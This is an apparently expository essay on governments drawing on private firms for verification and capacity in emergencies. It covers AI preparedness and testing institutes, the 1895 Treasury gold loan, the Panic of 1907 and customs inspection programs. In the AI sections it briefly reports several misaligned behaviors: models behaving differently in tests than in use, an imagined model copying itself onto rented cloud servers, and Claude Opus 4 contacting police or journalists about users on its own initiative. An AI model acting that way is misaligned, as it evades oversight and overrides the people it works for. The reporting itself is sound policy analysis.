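# Private firms as emergency providers of verification and capacity for governments

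## Why governments turn to private firms in emergencies

In some emergencies, governments turn to private firms for money or equipment they lack, or to check claims that officials cannot check themselves. Bankers supplied gold to the United States Treasury in 1895. Satellite and cloud companies helped keep Ukraine's government online after the Russian invasion of 2022, and in 2026, amid warnings about encryption, AI companies took on emergency cyber defense. Such help is often useful, but it leaves decisions of public importance to people who were not elected and whom officials sometimes cannot overrule.

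### Authority and resources

A government can fall short in an emergency because it lacks the legal authority to take the step needed. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a small example. In 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian agencies to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product within two days, but it could only encourage private companies to do the same.

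In other cases, a public body has the legal power to act but lacks the money, staff, equipment or knowledge. Ukraine's government had the authority to run its own wartime communications, but it owned nothing like Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. A government can also lack both legal power and resources. In the Panic of 1907, the United States had no central bank, so no public body had either a mandate to rescue failing trust companies or enough money to do it.

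The difference matters because a government cannot buy legal authority it lacks, or get engineers by passing a statute. A firm that makes up for missing resources sells or lends something to a government that can stay in charge, but a firm that makes up for missing authority uses its private rights to do what the state cannot order. For example, an AI company can cut off a dangerous customer under its own terms of service. If officials have no power to order that step, they probably have little say over whether or how the company takes it.

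### Verification, monitoring and capacity

Verification means checking whether a claim is true, with evidence that others can rely on. A company can learn a lot by testing its own product, but the test verifies nothing for outsiders who cannot inspect it. Monitoring is continuous observation that would reveal a change or a breach. An inspector who confirms on Monday that a data center runs only permitted work has verified that claim, but she needs monitoring to know whether it is still true on Tuesday. Capacity is the means to act, such as money, computing power, communications or skilled staff. Someone who discovers a dangerous AI system may still lack the capacity to shut it down.

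AI developers already do much of the testing and monitoring of their own systems. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. It finds that detection depends on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with limited validation by independent evaluators. It also warns that models may behave differently in tests than in use, which is a reason not to substitute testing before release for monitoring afterwards. The paper finds no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response, so even after a prompt warning, officials might disagree about whether an emergency had begun.

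### Four arrangements

In the loosest arrangement, a firm volunteers its help and can withdraw it at will. The government can refuse the help but cannot demand more. The US government first gained access to unreleased AI models this way. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that let the government's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release. Egan and colleagues judged that these agreements had worked so far, but that participation was uneven and could stop. For example, the documents that Google and xAI published with Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government.

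A government can instead start the arrangement itself by hiring a firm, with a contract and a budget. American federal contracts ordinarily allow the government to terminate for its own convenience. The firm has less freedom to leave, because it must perform what it promised or face a claim for breach, though it can decline to renew. A government that starts to bargain after the emergency has begun bargains badly. One answer is to hire early and keep the relationship going. The United States has 44 federally funded research and development centers, which are outside institutions with privileged access to government data and staff. The Commerce Department already uses one, operated by the MITRE Corporation, for its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence.

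A convened consortium is a group of firms that an official brings together but does not command. Any firm can leave, and the consortium ends when too few remain to do the job or when the official stops convening it. Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, in which companies in one industry exchange data on cyber threats with each other and government, are similar but milder and more permanent, since industry usually leads them and public policy supports them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for such a center for AI security. Persuasion of this sort still relies on law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protected companies that shared such data, lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Egan and colleagues warned that the resulting legal uncertainty could undermine the new center from its launch.

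In the last arrangement, a legislature or regulator sets a standard and licenses firms to work to it before an emergency. The regulator can revoke the license and the firm can surrender it, usually on terms set in the license. Proposals for independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government would authorize to check AI companies against a standard, follow this pattern. Such a system is slow to build, but it gives everyone time to argue about terms. Chatham House, a British policy institute, similarly argues for drafting agreements before a crisis, because decision-makers have little time during one and should not negotiate from scratch. In practice, governments have mostly waited until a crisis to make arrangements. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's work on the financial crisis of 2007–08,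 the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, in which governments and their partners built response networks during the crisis.

All four differ from ordering firms to act. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets an American president direct domestic industry for national defense, and the government used it during the pandemic to prioritize production of health-care equipment. A government with such a power does not need firms to volunteer if it knows what to order.

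### Who chooses, who checks, who can stop

A provider has a conflict of interest when a stake gives it a reason to judge or act differently than its task requires. Even an honest, careful evaluator has one if they hope for repeat business from the company they are testing. Assessing any provider therefore requires establishing who chose it and who pays it.

AI developers who disclose problems with their own models can suffer for it in ways that those who stay silent do not. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to contact the police or journalists about serious misconduct by a user. The company drew criticism for this, and later tests found that several rival models sometimes did the same. Egan and colleagues also cite a report that one developer received legal advice against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological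 and nuclear dangers, because of possible liability. This does not prove that developers hide results, but it suggests that governments should expect them to report less when the results are worse.

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone able to impose consequences. At the 2024 Seoul summit on AI safety, Google agreed to report publicly on its systems' capabilities and on how outsiders had helped assess them. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about a year later, it took three weeks to publish a brief document and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. Sixty British parliamentarians objected, which may have embarrassed Google, but the promise was voluntary and carried no penalty. The next question is therefore who can check the provider's work and who can punish the provider.

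A provider's power to decide is legitimate when the people affected have good reason to accept it. A statute or their consent can provide that reason. Necessity may also do so for a while, when nobody else can do the job, but it becomes a weaker reason as the emergency continues and the public body has had time to find an alternative. Legitimacy matters most when people cannot do without the service, because whoever can withdraw it can block everything that depends on it. It therefore matters who has that power and whether anyone could replace the service in time.

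The answers to these questions are mixed for the 2024 agreements on model testing. The government pays its own testers, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But the companies decide whether to take part and can leave, and officials cannot penalize a company that shares too little.

### The American shortfall in AI

Egan and colleagues describe AI risk as a public problem in private hands, because the government has the mandate to protect national security but the companies that build the models know the most about how they work. Their budget figures illustrate the gap. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, received just under $1.1 billion in fiscal year 2025, and only $10–20 million of that went to CAISI. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to receive $88 million for fiscal year 2026. American private investment in AI was $109.1 billion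 in 2024. The CNAS report recommends $59.2 million a year for CAISI, about 0.05 percent of that private total.

Low government pay makes the problem worse. The highest salary in the institute's AI evaluation budget was $164,000 a year, while a job on OpenAI's evaluation team paid $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity. Most people who can test a frontier model can also build one, so the government has to compete with the best-paid work in the field.

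AI companies also depend on governments. The U.S. government holds classified knowledge about weapons that no AI company has, and since early 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration has helped Anthropic assess nuclear risks from its models. Without this kind of help, an AI company would probably struggle to recognize some of the worst things its model could do.

The US government's legal authority to demand information from AI developers is also limited. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to subpoena information from industry for national defense. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order that required developers of powerful models to submit reports. Critics objected that he was stretching a defense law into peacetime regulation, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The Act's key authorities expired on September 30, 2025, and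 Congress had not renewed them by November 1, when the CNAS research ended.

A year later the federal testing center looked weaker, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and an allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent head, after one director lost the job within days in April and the next resigned within months. It had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political staff could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president might bring the center more money. It would be a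 mistake to assume that a government evaluator is free of accountability and conflict-of-interest problems.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the center into law and authorize funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). This is an early step, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records many promises of AI oversight from incoming committee chairs, but no settled plan for what form it will take.

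### What British officials could not compel

Britain spends far more on testing, and its problem is mostly a lack of authority. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, reported that the government lacked the powers it would need in an AI emergency. According to TIME, which saw the report before publication, the missing powers included those to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to their models. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, warned that officials would be relying on existing statutes that were 20 or 50 years old and not written with AI in mind. Within hours of a disaster, they might try to use a power and find that it didn't work. The government instead had voluntary commitments from the companies, which the report called "imperfect and fragile", as Gevao notes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary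 for the law firm Burges Salmon.

The report's 34 proposals were meant for a long-promised AI bill. They would let ministers obtain information, direct companies and cut off access to models during a crisis, and would require companies to report serious incidents. Shaffer Shane presented them as an alternative to regulating the models themselves, a way to prepare for the results if, as expected, dangerous models spread more widely than anyone would like.

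A separate cybersecurity bill was one chance to address some of this. In a February 2026 committee debate (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*), the government called the bill "technology-agnostic" and cited the AI Security Institute as part of its answer to AI risks. The amendment under discussion was dropped. Written evidence published by the UK Parliament criticised the bill for not requiring intelligence about incidents to be shared with the institute. The government would therefore be relying on an expert body without guaranteeing it the incident data.

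### Deriving what a state needs

Budget comparisons and lists of missing powers don't establish how much capability would be enough. Mengesha and colleagues, writing in August 2026, propose a way to work this out without first forecasting which disaster will happen. They build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. Within each class they pick three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This is meant to keep the scenarios varied. In an earlier American planning exercise, 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was skewed toward terrorism too.

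They then define a capability as a function applied to a target, for instance "contain" applied to "computing power". One of their illustrations is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Who would notice, which agency would own the problem, and what legal power would let it order a shutdown? Raters put each capability through three gates for each scenario:

- Does the capability answer a need that the scenario creates?
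- Could a competent government deploy it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it, or is there a substitute?

Each capability is also scored from 1 to 3 for effectiveness (E) and for harmful side effects (X). A government then chooses a decision rule. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it applies there, E is at least 2, and X is at most 2. Its priority is the share of scenarios in which it counts. A more cautious government could use the same ratings but count only capabilities that have no substitute.

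The pilot's numbers are illustrative, because the team did the rating itself and rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Coordination, which means mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, under which mobilizing institutions fell to 4 percent of scenarios and containing a deployed model rose to 32 percent. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a state with most of them might still fail.

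The method identifies the capabilities a state would need, but finding out which of them a particular state has would take a separate audit. Even so, 12 of the 13 capabilities looked hard to improvise, and those that act on new private infrastructure, such as chips and models, tended to be the least available. A government that had not prepared would have to ask the infrastructure's owners to provide them.

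## 1895–1913: Bankers rescue the US Treasury and the banks

A lender of last resort lends in a panic, when nobody else will. It usually lends to banks that are solvent but short of cash, meaning they own more than they owe but can't sell their assets as fast as depositors want their money. Lending to such a bank prevents a needless failure, while lending to an insolvent one probably just adds to the losses. So the lender needs plenty of money and a quick way to tell which borrowers are sound.

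Central banks now lend to stop financial panics, but the United States had no central bank between 1836 and the founding of the Federal Reserve. Moen and Rodgers (2025), in the *Introduction* to their history of the period's rescues, describe three separate stocks of money that could have ended a panic, held by the Treasury, by American banks, and by European investors and central banks. No public body could combine them. J. Pierpont Morgan, a New York banker whose family also had a firm in London, learned to combine them by trial and error. Moen and Rodgers find that he or his predecessors arranged last-resort loans in nine of the thirteen recessions between 1857 and 1908.

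### The gold loan of 1895

In 1895 the government was the borrower in trouble. The Treasury redeemed paper dollars in gold to keep the country on the gold standard, and its secretaries treated $100 million of gold as the least they could safely hold. *The Belmont-Morgan Syndicate as an Optimal Investment Banking Contract* (Garber and Grilli, 1985) explains why the Treasury kept losing gold. By law it could not cancel the notes it redeemed, and because it was running a deficit, it spent them again. Their new holders could then redeem them for more gold. In 1894 the Treasury sold two $50 million bond issues for gold, but buyers soon recovered gold by handing in notes. In January 1895 alone, people withdrew $45 million in gold.

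President Grover Cleveland wanted to sell bonds that promised repayment in gold. The bonds Congress had already authorized promised only "coin", which could mean silver. In his *Message Regarding the Financial Crisis* of January 28, Cleveland told Congress that the emergency was now threatening enough to require its help, but Congress refused. When he met Morgan at the White House, he still hoped Congress would change its mind. According to American Heritage, a telephone call during the meeting brought word that the Treasury's New York vaults held only $9 million in gold. Morgan said he knew of $12 million in drafts that might arrive at any moment.

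An 1862 law, Section 3700 of the Revised Statutes, let the Treasury secretary buy coin with any bonds that Congress had already authorized, on whatever terms he thought best for the public. Because this counted as buying coin and not as selling bonds, he could also ask the seller for extra services without going back to Congress. But the government still couldn't offer the bonds that investors wanted most.

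The Treasury signed a contract on February 8 with Morgan's firm and with August Belmont & Company, which represented the Rothschilds of London. The syndicate promised 3.5 million ounces of gold coin, worth $65.1 million at the legal rate of about $18.60 an ounce. The Treasury paid with $62.3 million of thirty-year coin bonds at 4 percent interest, so the syndicate gave about $104.50 in gold for each $100 bond, and the yield was 3.75 percent. The contract gave the Treasury ten days to switch to 3 percent gold bonds if Congress approved them, but Congress did not. The coin bonds cost about $540,000 a year more in interest than the gold bonds would have, or about $16 million over thirty years, partly offset by a smaller principal to repay.

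At least half the gold had to come from Europe, so that the syndicate could not get it all by withdrawing gold from the Treasury. The bankers also promised to protect the Treasury against withdrawals as far as they could while the contract ran. When people exchanged notes for gold, the syndicate replaced the gold and took the notes, which paid no interest. It supplied another $25 million in gold this way. It also borrowed pounds in London and sold them in New York, so that importers with British bills to pay had less reason to ship gold.

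No single ordinary lender could have sold the government this capacity. But the bankers' promise to do what was in their power was hard to check, and Garber and Grilli suggest that the Treasury insisted on European gold partly to ensure that some foreign credit backed it. Only four member firms are known, and any others remained secret.

The syndicate resold the bonds for $68.8 million, $3.7 million more than it had agreed to pay. Its net profit was smaller, because it had to pay for shipping and it lost interest on the notes it held. The bonds' market price soon rose from about $110 to $124, which gave the first buyers a paper gain of more than $8 million. Garber and Grilli think the syndicate sold cheaply on purpose, to reward foreign-exchange dealers for helping to protect the gold reserve. The year was not unusually profitable for Morgan's firms. Moen and Rodgers put their combined profit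 from all business at $2.0 million in 1895, compared with $1.7 million in 1894 and $2.4 million in 1896.

Critics objected to the price. A newspaper's *Washington Letter* of February 11 (Ann Arbor District Library) complained that weeks of negotiation had produced a yield of 3.75 percent when the same bankers would have taken 3 percent on gold bonds. The comparison was fair, but Congress had ruled out gold bonds. A better objection is that the Treasury negotiated hurriedly with one syndicate and never tested whether somebody else would pay more. The bonds' jump to $124 suggests that the Treasury sold them too cheaply, though part of the jump may have come from the rescue itself, which made the bonds safer.

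The relief lasted less than a year. In a second message that December, Cleveland told Congress that the reserve had fallen to little more than $79 million, despite more than $162 million of bond sales. Morgan proposed another syndicate for a $100 million loan in 1896, but the government did not accept the proposal.

### The Panic of 1907

By 1907 the greatest danger came from New York's trust companies, state-chartered firms that took deposits like banks but could invest in riskier assets, such as real estate and shares. They kept cash equal to about 5 percent of deposits, while national banks kept 25 percent. Their assets had grown to about $1.2 billion, nearly as much as those of the city's national banks.

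The trusts also were not members of the New York Clearing House, the association through which banks settled checks drawn on one another. In 1903 it ruled that any outside firm using its services must hold cash equal to at least 10 percent of deposits, and the trusts left. Moen and Tallman (1999), in *Why Didn't the United States Establish a Central Bank*, argue that this left the Clearing House knowing dangerously little about the trusts. It had up-to-date information on its members' balance sheets and could send examiners into their offices, so it could judge fairly quickly whether they were solvent, but it had almost no power to examine a trust.

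The panic began after October 16, when two speculators, F. Augustus Heinze and Charles Morse, lost heavily trying to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors rushed to withdraw money from banks connected with the two men. The Clearing House examined those that were members, declared them solvent, offered them loans and forced out their managers. The runs then stopped.

Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907* describes how the fear spread to the Knickerbocker Trust, whose president was an associate of Morse. Depositors began to withdraw their money. On October 21 the trust's bank asked the Clearing House to lend to the trust, but the Clearing House was keeping its resources for members. The next request went to Morgan, who asked Benjamin Strong, a young banker who later ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, to examine the Knickerbocker's books. Strong couldn't establish in the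 time available whether the trust was solvent, so Morgan refused to help. The trust closed the next day, after paying out nearly $8 million.

The inconclusive check of the Knickerbocker had the same effect as a bad result would have had. Tallman (2012), in *The Panic of 1907*, finds no clear evidence that the Knickerbocker was insolvent. It reopened in March 1908, but with $2.4 million of new capital, so the reopening does not prove that it was sound in October 1907.

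The next major run was on the Trust Company of America. Strong and his colleagues examined its books overnight and judged it sound enough to help. This gave the lenders enough confidence to act, and Morgan now agreed to lend against collateral, although one biographer, cited by Moen and Tallman, wrote that James Stillman of National City Bank had to persuade him. Depositors kept withdrawing money for two more weeks. Strong's work had verified the company's condition privately for a few bankers, but no institution that knew the trusts and stood ready to support them had made a comparable announcement to the public.

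Trouble at the trusts then spread to the stock exchange, because brokers relied on the trusts for same-day loans. On October 22 the annual interest rate on brokers' overnight loans jumped from 9.5 to 70 percent, and two days later reached 100 percent. Morgan collected cash from large financial and industrial companies and had it taken to the exchange floor. Moen and Rodgers list a first pool of $25 million, lent by auction at 60 percent, and a second of $10 million at 35 percent. These high rates drew in frightened lenders but made it expensive to rely on private money. Tallman calls the pools inefficient and clumsy.

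The Treasury helped by depositing about $25 million in New York banks without charging interest. Morgan advised Treasury Secretary George Cortelyou on where to put it, so a private banker was helping to direct public money in a market where he did business. Federal law limited such deposits to national banks, so the trusts could receive the money only indirectly. Unlike a modern central bank, the Treasury could not create more money. It had to draw on its budget surplus and maintain its gold reserve. It added a total of more than $40 million to the system, but according to Tallman it had effectively exhausted its means by October 25.

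### How banks replaced cash with certificates

On October 26 the Clearing House began to issue loan certificates, a kind of IOU that members accepted in place of cash when settling checks with one another. According to Tallman and Moen's *Liquidity Creation without a Lender of Last Resort* (2007), a bank pledged loans or securities to the Clearing House and received certificates worth up to 75 percent of the collateral's market value. The borrower paid 6 percent interest to whichever bank held the certificates, and all the members jointly guaranteed the certificates.

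Suppose a bank has $25 million in cash and $85 million in loans. It owes $100 million to depositors, and the remaining $10 million is its capital. Some customers write checks that leave it owing $15 million to other banks, and others withdraw $15 million in cash. The bank needs $30 million but has only $25 million. It could demand repayment of its loans, but if every bank does that at once, borrowers have to sell shares and other assets in a falling market. Instead, it pledges $20 million of its loans and borrows $15 million in certificates.

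| $ million | At the start | After borrowing certificates | After paying other banks | After paying cash to customers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cash | 25 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Certificates held | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| **Total assets** | **110** | **125** | **110** | **95** |
| Deposits | 100 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Certificates owed | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Capital | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
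| **Total liabilities and capital** | **110** | **125** | **110** | **95** |

The bank has met all the demands without calling in any loans and still has $10 million in cash. The banks it paid hold certificates that earn interest. If it fails, they can claim payment from the whole Clearing House, so they do not need to investigate it themselves. The Clearing House's loan committee does that for them when it inspects the collateral.

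The public could not legally use the certificates as money, and banks could not count them toward their required reserves. On the day it approved them, the Clearing House also restricted how much cash depositors could withdraw from its members. Cash became so scarce that in mid-November people paid up to 4 percent extra to exchange bank deposits for it. The economist O. M. W. Sprague, writing in 1910, called the delay in issuing certificates the Clearing House's most serious mistake of the panic. Morgan came to support the certificates only during the crisis.

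The amount of certificates outstanding peaked at $87.9 million in the week ending December 21. The city's six largest national banks had borrowed $53 million of certificates, although their cash reserves fell by only about $27 million between August 22 and December 3. They increased their lending by more than $40 million over the same period. Tallman and Moen conclude that these banks deliberately borrowed more than they needed in order to support the whole market, acting together as a private lender of last resort.

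The evidence for extra borrowing is good, though the $27 million figure compares only two dates, and gold was already arriving from Europe by the second. The banks' reserves had probably fallen further in between. The six banks also had a strong private reason to provide this public benefit. Almost a third of their lending was to the stock market, so a collapse there would have hurt them badly.

One of the six, Hanover Bank, borrowed no certificates. Its president chaired the committee that approved them and set the collateral requirements. Tallman and Moen suspect that he chose not to borrow to avoid a conflict of interest, which would have been an unusually strict standard for the time.

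The certificates gave the banks time, but ending the panic took gold from abroad. Net imports passed $100 million in early January 1908, about when New York's banks got their reserves back above the legal minimum.

### What the rescuers gained

The national banks competed with the trusts they were helping, so the bankers deciding how soon to help could expect to gain from the trusts' troubles. In February 1907, Stillman urged his deputy to build up cash before the next panic. If they could help customers after trusts had closed, he wrote, "we will have all the business we want for many years." Between August and December, the trusts lost more than 36 percent of their deposits, while deposits at New York's national banks rose by about 6 percent. Stillman's letter does not show that anyone withheld help to damage a rival, and holding extra cash was prudent.

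The purchase of the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company raised a sharper conflict. The brokerage Moore & Schley had borrowed heavily against the company's shares. If the brokerage failed, its lenders might dump the shares, and the losses could spread to other firms. Morgan backed a plan for United States Steel, which he had organized in 1901, to buy the company's shares with U.S. Steel bonds, which lenders were more willing to accept. The deal might have broken antitrust law, so two of the steel company's leaders, Elbert Gary and Henry Clay Frick, went to see President Theodore Roosevelt in early November, and he told them he would not object.

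Critics charged that US Steel had used the panic to take over a competitor with valuable coal and iron ore, on terms it could not have got in normal times. They argued that a loan could have saved the brokerage without a merger. Defenders replied that the problem was the shares, which nobody could sell quickly, and that another loan would have left lenders with the same doubtful collateral. Moen and Rodgers list an $18 million rescue of Moore & Schley at 6 percent interest and class it with deals in which Morgan could not get adequate collateral. That gives the defense some support but does not show that a takeover was the only remedy.

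The government sued US Steel in 1911, partly over this purchase, and in 1920 the Supreme Court ruled that the company had not broken the law. The Court did not decide whether the panic had made the purchase necessary. Whether or not it was necessary, the arrangement was weak because the buyers described the emergency to Roosevelt, proposed the solution and stood to benefit from it, and he had little time to get independent advice.

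Moen and Rodgers report that Morgan's firms lost $21.5 million in 1907, then made $13.3 million in 1908. The 1907 loss does not show whether he or US Steel profited from a particular deal, but it is evidence against the idea that he made a fortune from the whole crisis or that the panic was simply a money-making scheme.

### From private power to a public lender

In 1912 and 1913 a House subcommittee led by Arsène Pujo investigated whether a few bankers controlled American credit. It questioned Morgan in public in December 1912. He denied having such power and said he lent based on a borrower's character. The subcommittee concluded that a small group of financiers had gained great control over money and credit, partly by sitting on the boards of banks and the companies that borrowed from them. The inquiry brought the bankers some accountability five years after the 1907 panic, but it could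 not provide emergency loans in a future panic.

The Federal Reserve Act of December 1913 created a public institution that could make emergency loans to banks, so they no longer had to wait for a committee of their peers to meet and decide that conditions were bad enough. The new system did not end the use of private rescuers. In 1998, the New York Fed brought banks together to save the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management.

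Historians disagree about how much the Panic of 1907 contributed to the Federal Reserve Act. The usual account treats the central bank as a response to the panic, but earlier panics had done comparable economic damage without producing one. Moen and Tallman argue that 1907 was different because the panic started among large institutions that the Clearing House could neither examine nor control. In their view, this persuaded New York's leading bankers to support reform, which Congress was unlikely to pass without them. They recount that Stillman dismissed the banker Paul Warburg's proposal for a central bank in 1903, then came back to ask for the paper during the panic. The story comes from Warburg's memoirs, so it may flatter him.

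Other scholars put more weight on the banking troubles of the 1890s, Senator Nelson Aldrich's interest in European central banks, or New York bankers' wish to compete abroad. Tallman judges that these explanations can all be true. He also doubts that the panic proved a central bank necessary. In 1908 Congress passed the Aldrich–Vreeland Act, which provided for emergency currency, and Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz later suggested that it had prevented a panic in 1914. Admitting the trusts to the Clearing House might also have helped. In Chicago, where trusts belonged to the clearing house, they stayed relatively stable in 1907.

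The panic probably explains when reform came and why bankers supported it better than it explains the law Congress passed. New York bankers helped Aldrich draft a plan in 1910 that would have required all banks and trusts to join a central reserve system, but the plan failed. The Federal Reserve Act left many state-chartered institutions free to stay out. In the early 1930s the Federal Reserve tried to protect its members while thousands of banks outside the system failed, much as the Clearing House had put its own members first in 1907.

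## 1985–2005: Inspection companies and scientists check what states could not

When Benjamin Strong examined the trusts' books in 1907, he was working for bankers who would decide whether to lend. Later in the century, states began to rely on outsiders who only did the checking. Governments hired inspection companies to value their imports. An American environmental group then put seismometers near a Soviet nuclear test site, and the United Nations later hired some of the same inspection companies to watch Iraq's trade under sanctions. Customs fraud was a chronic problem and rarely a sudden emergency, but the best measurements of whether hired checkers work come from customs inspection.

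### How a company inspects imports

Import duty is usually a percentage of a shipment's value, so an importer can save money by understating its value or misdescribing the goods as a type with a lower tariff. A customs officer may take a bribe to overlook this. Rome (2015), in *The Background, Requirements, and Future of the GATT/WTO Preshipment Inspection Agreement*, explains that developing countries hired inspectors because corruption and a lack of infrastructure, staff and experience kept them from monitoring imports themselves.

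Pre-shipment inspection moves the check on goods to the exporting country, out of reach of customs officers who might take bribes. After placing an order, the importer notifies the inspection company's local office. The company's agents abroad examine the goods at the exporter's premises or the port, then report their quantity, value and tariff category to the importing government. They often seal the container too. Customs officers still collect the duty when the goods arrive.

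If an importer declares a $100,000 shipment at $60,000 and the tariff is 20 percent, the importer pays $12,000 in duty instead of $20,000. With the inspector's report, a finance ministry can see that $8,000 is missing and ask both the importer and the customs officer why. The report is useful only if someone at the ministry compares the inspector's valuation with the declared one.

The company typically charges about 1 percent of the value inspected, with a minimum of around $250. In most countries the government pays. This avoids the conflict of interest that arises when firms pay their own inspectors, which a later experiment with auditors in Gujarat, India, tried to remove.

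### Indonesia replaces its customs officers

Indonesia started the first such program in 1985. The Wall Street Journal's *Indonesian firms worry about changes at ports* (1997) reports that before then, importers complained of needing more than 35 signatures to clear cargo, each of which could mean a payment. Oil companies that needed one spare part often ordered three, hoping that one would arrive. Customs officers kept asking for bribes even after the government raised their pay tenfold.

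In April 1985 President Suharto pensioned off nearly half of Indonesia's 13,000 customs officers and hired Société Générale de Surveillance (SGS), a Geneva inspection company that had proposed the program. For most cargo worth $5,000 or more, SGS confirmed the contents and calculated the duty, and the remaining officers only looked at reports filed through the company. A decree, Presiden Republik Indonesia (1985), suspended several customs rules, including those on calculating and paying import duty. The government had the authority to run its ports but lacked staff it could trust.

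Goods moved much faster and duty revenue rose, but some politicians thought the country should do its own customs work. In 1991 the government gave customs back most of its powers and moved the inspections to a new company, owned 76 percent by the Finance Ministry and 20 percent by SGS. Customs regained full control on April 1, 1997. The chairman of the importers' association said many companies had stockpiled supplies in case the ports became congested, and he doubted that the new system would stop corruption.

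The debate over private customs inspection in Indonesia continued in later years. In 2002 the International Monetary Fund recommended reappointing a surveyor to deal with smuggling, which the customs chief called disappointing (Asia Pulse, *Minister disappointed with IMF trade recommendation*, 2002). In 2025 the finance minister warned that the president was prepared to bring back SGS and that 16,000 customs employees could be sent home (The Jakarta Post, *Prabowo threatens to freeze customs as smuggling cases mount*, 2025). The customs chief promised reforms to avoid repeating what he called the "dark history" of 1985 to 1995 (The Jakarta Post, *Customs office vows to get its act together amid dissolution threats*, 2025).

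Forty years later, Indonesia was still considering the same substitute. The chapter *Integrity in Customs* warns that governments have sometimes hired inspectors as a quick fix to work around corruption without dealing with it. *Mutual supervision in preshipment inspection programs* (Dequiedt, Geourjon and Rota-Graziosi, 2012) concludes from a theoretical model that a government cannot consistently use one inspection program both to fight corruption and to modernize customs.

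### Did governments collect more duty?

By the end of 2000, 50 countries had tried pre-shipment inspection. Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, tested whether it raised revenue, using data from 104 developing countries between 1980 and 2000. Poorer and more corrupt countries were likelier to hire inspectors, so comparing countries with and without programs would mislead. Yang instead looked at how each country's duties changed when its program began, using an equation of this form:

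ln(import duties) = a × program + b × ln(other taxes) + country effect + year effect + country trend + error

The program variable is 1 when inspection is active and 0 otherwise, so *a* measures the change that comes with inspection. The country effect removes fixed differences between countries, the year effect removes worldwide changes, and the trend lets each country's duties grow at their own rate. Including other taxes helps separate the effect of inspection from general improvement in the economy or tax collection.

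Duty revenue rose by 15–30 percent in a program's first five years, while other tax revenue hardly changed. Countries also recorded about 7 percent more of the imports their trading partners reported sending them, which suggests importers were hiding less. The estimated gain was larger in older programs, but Yang treats that as speculative because other taxes also rose in those later years.

To calculate whether inspection paid for itself, Yang used the lowest estimate. If a country imports $100 million of goods and inspects 90 percent of them at a 1 percent fee, it pays $0.9 million. The duties it collects rise from $15.25 million to $17.54 million, so it gains about $2.60 for each dollar of fees. The calculation leaves out costs to importers, such as those from delays.

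Governments might reform customs in other ways when they hire inspection companies, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of inspection. Yang addressed this by looking only at changes within periods when the national leader, finance minister and customs chief all stayed the same, and the early effect got larger. This helps, but it doesn't rule out other reforms. In Indonesia, all three officials held their posts from 1984 to 1988, so the test can't separate the effect of inspection from that of removing nearly half the customs officers. Only 19 countries had data from both before and after their programs began, so a few such cases could affect the result. Estimates for individual countries are also mixed. In one set, undervaluation increased in Indonesia and Argentina after inspection began and fell in the Philippines.

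### Smugglers change their methods

In the Philippines, an inspection program succeeded at its assigned task and still lost money. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008) covers a period when the government required inspection only for imports from nine Asian countries and territories. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so smugglers split up their cargo or understated its value to stay under the threshold. The government lowered the threshold to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 in November.

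Imports from all other countries served as a control group, because the change did not affect them. Goods bound for export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers could import materials duty-free, were exempt from inspection throughout.

| Share of imports, by value | Before (Nov. 1989–Apr. 1990) | After (Nov. 1990–Feb. 1992) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shipments of $500–5,000, inspected countries | 5.07% | 3.67% |
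| Shipments of $500–5,000, other countries | 1.89% | 1.92% |
| Shipments to export zones, inspected countries | 4.89% | 9.09% |
| Shipments to export zones, other countries | 5.24% | 5.73% |

Small shipments became less common, as the government wanted, but much of the trade seems to have moved to the export zones. In Yang's regressions, small shipments fell by 1.7 percentage points as a share of imports from the inspected countries, and zone shipments rose by 2.7 points. He could not rule out that total duty avoidance stayed the same.

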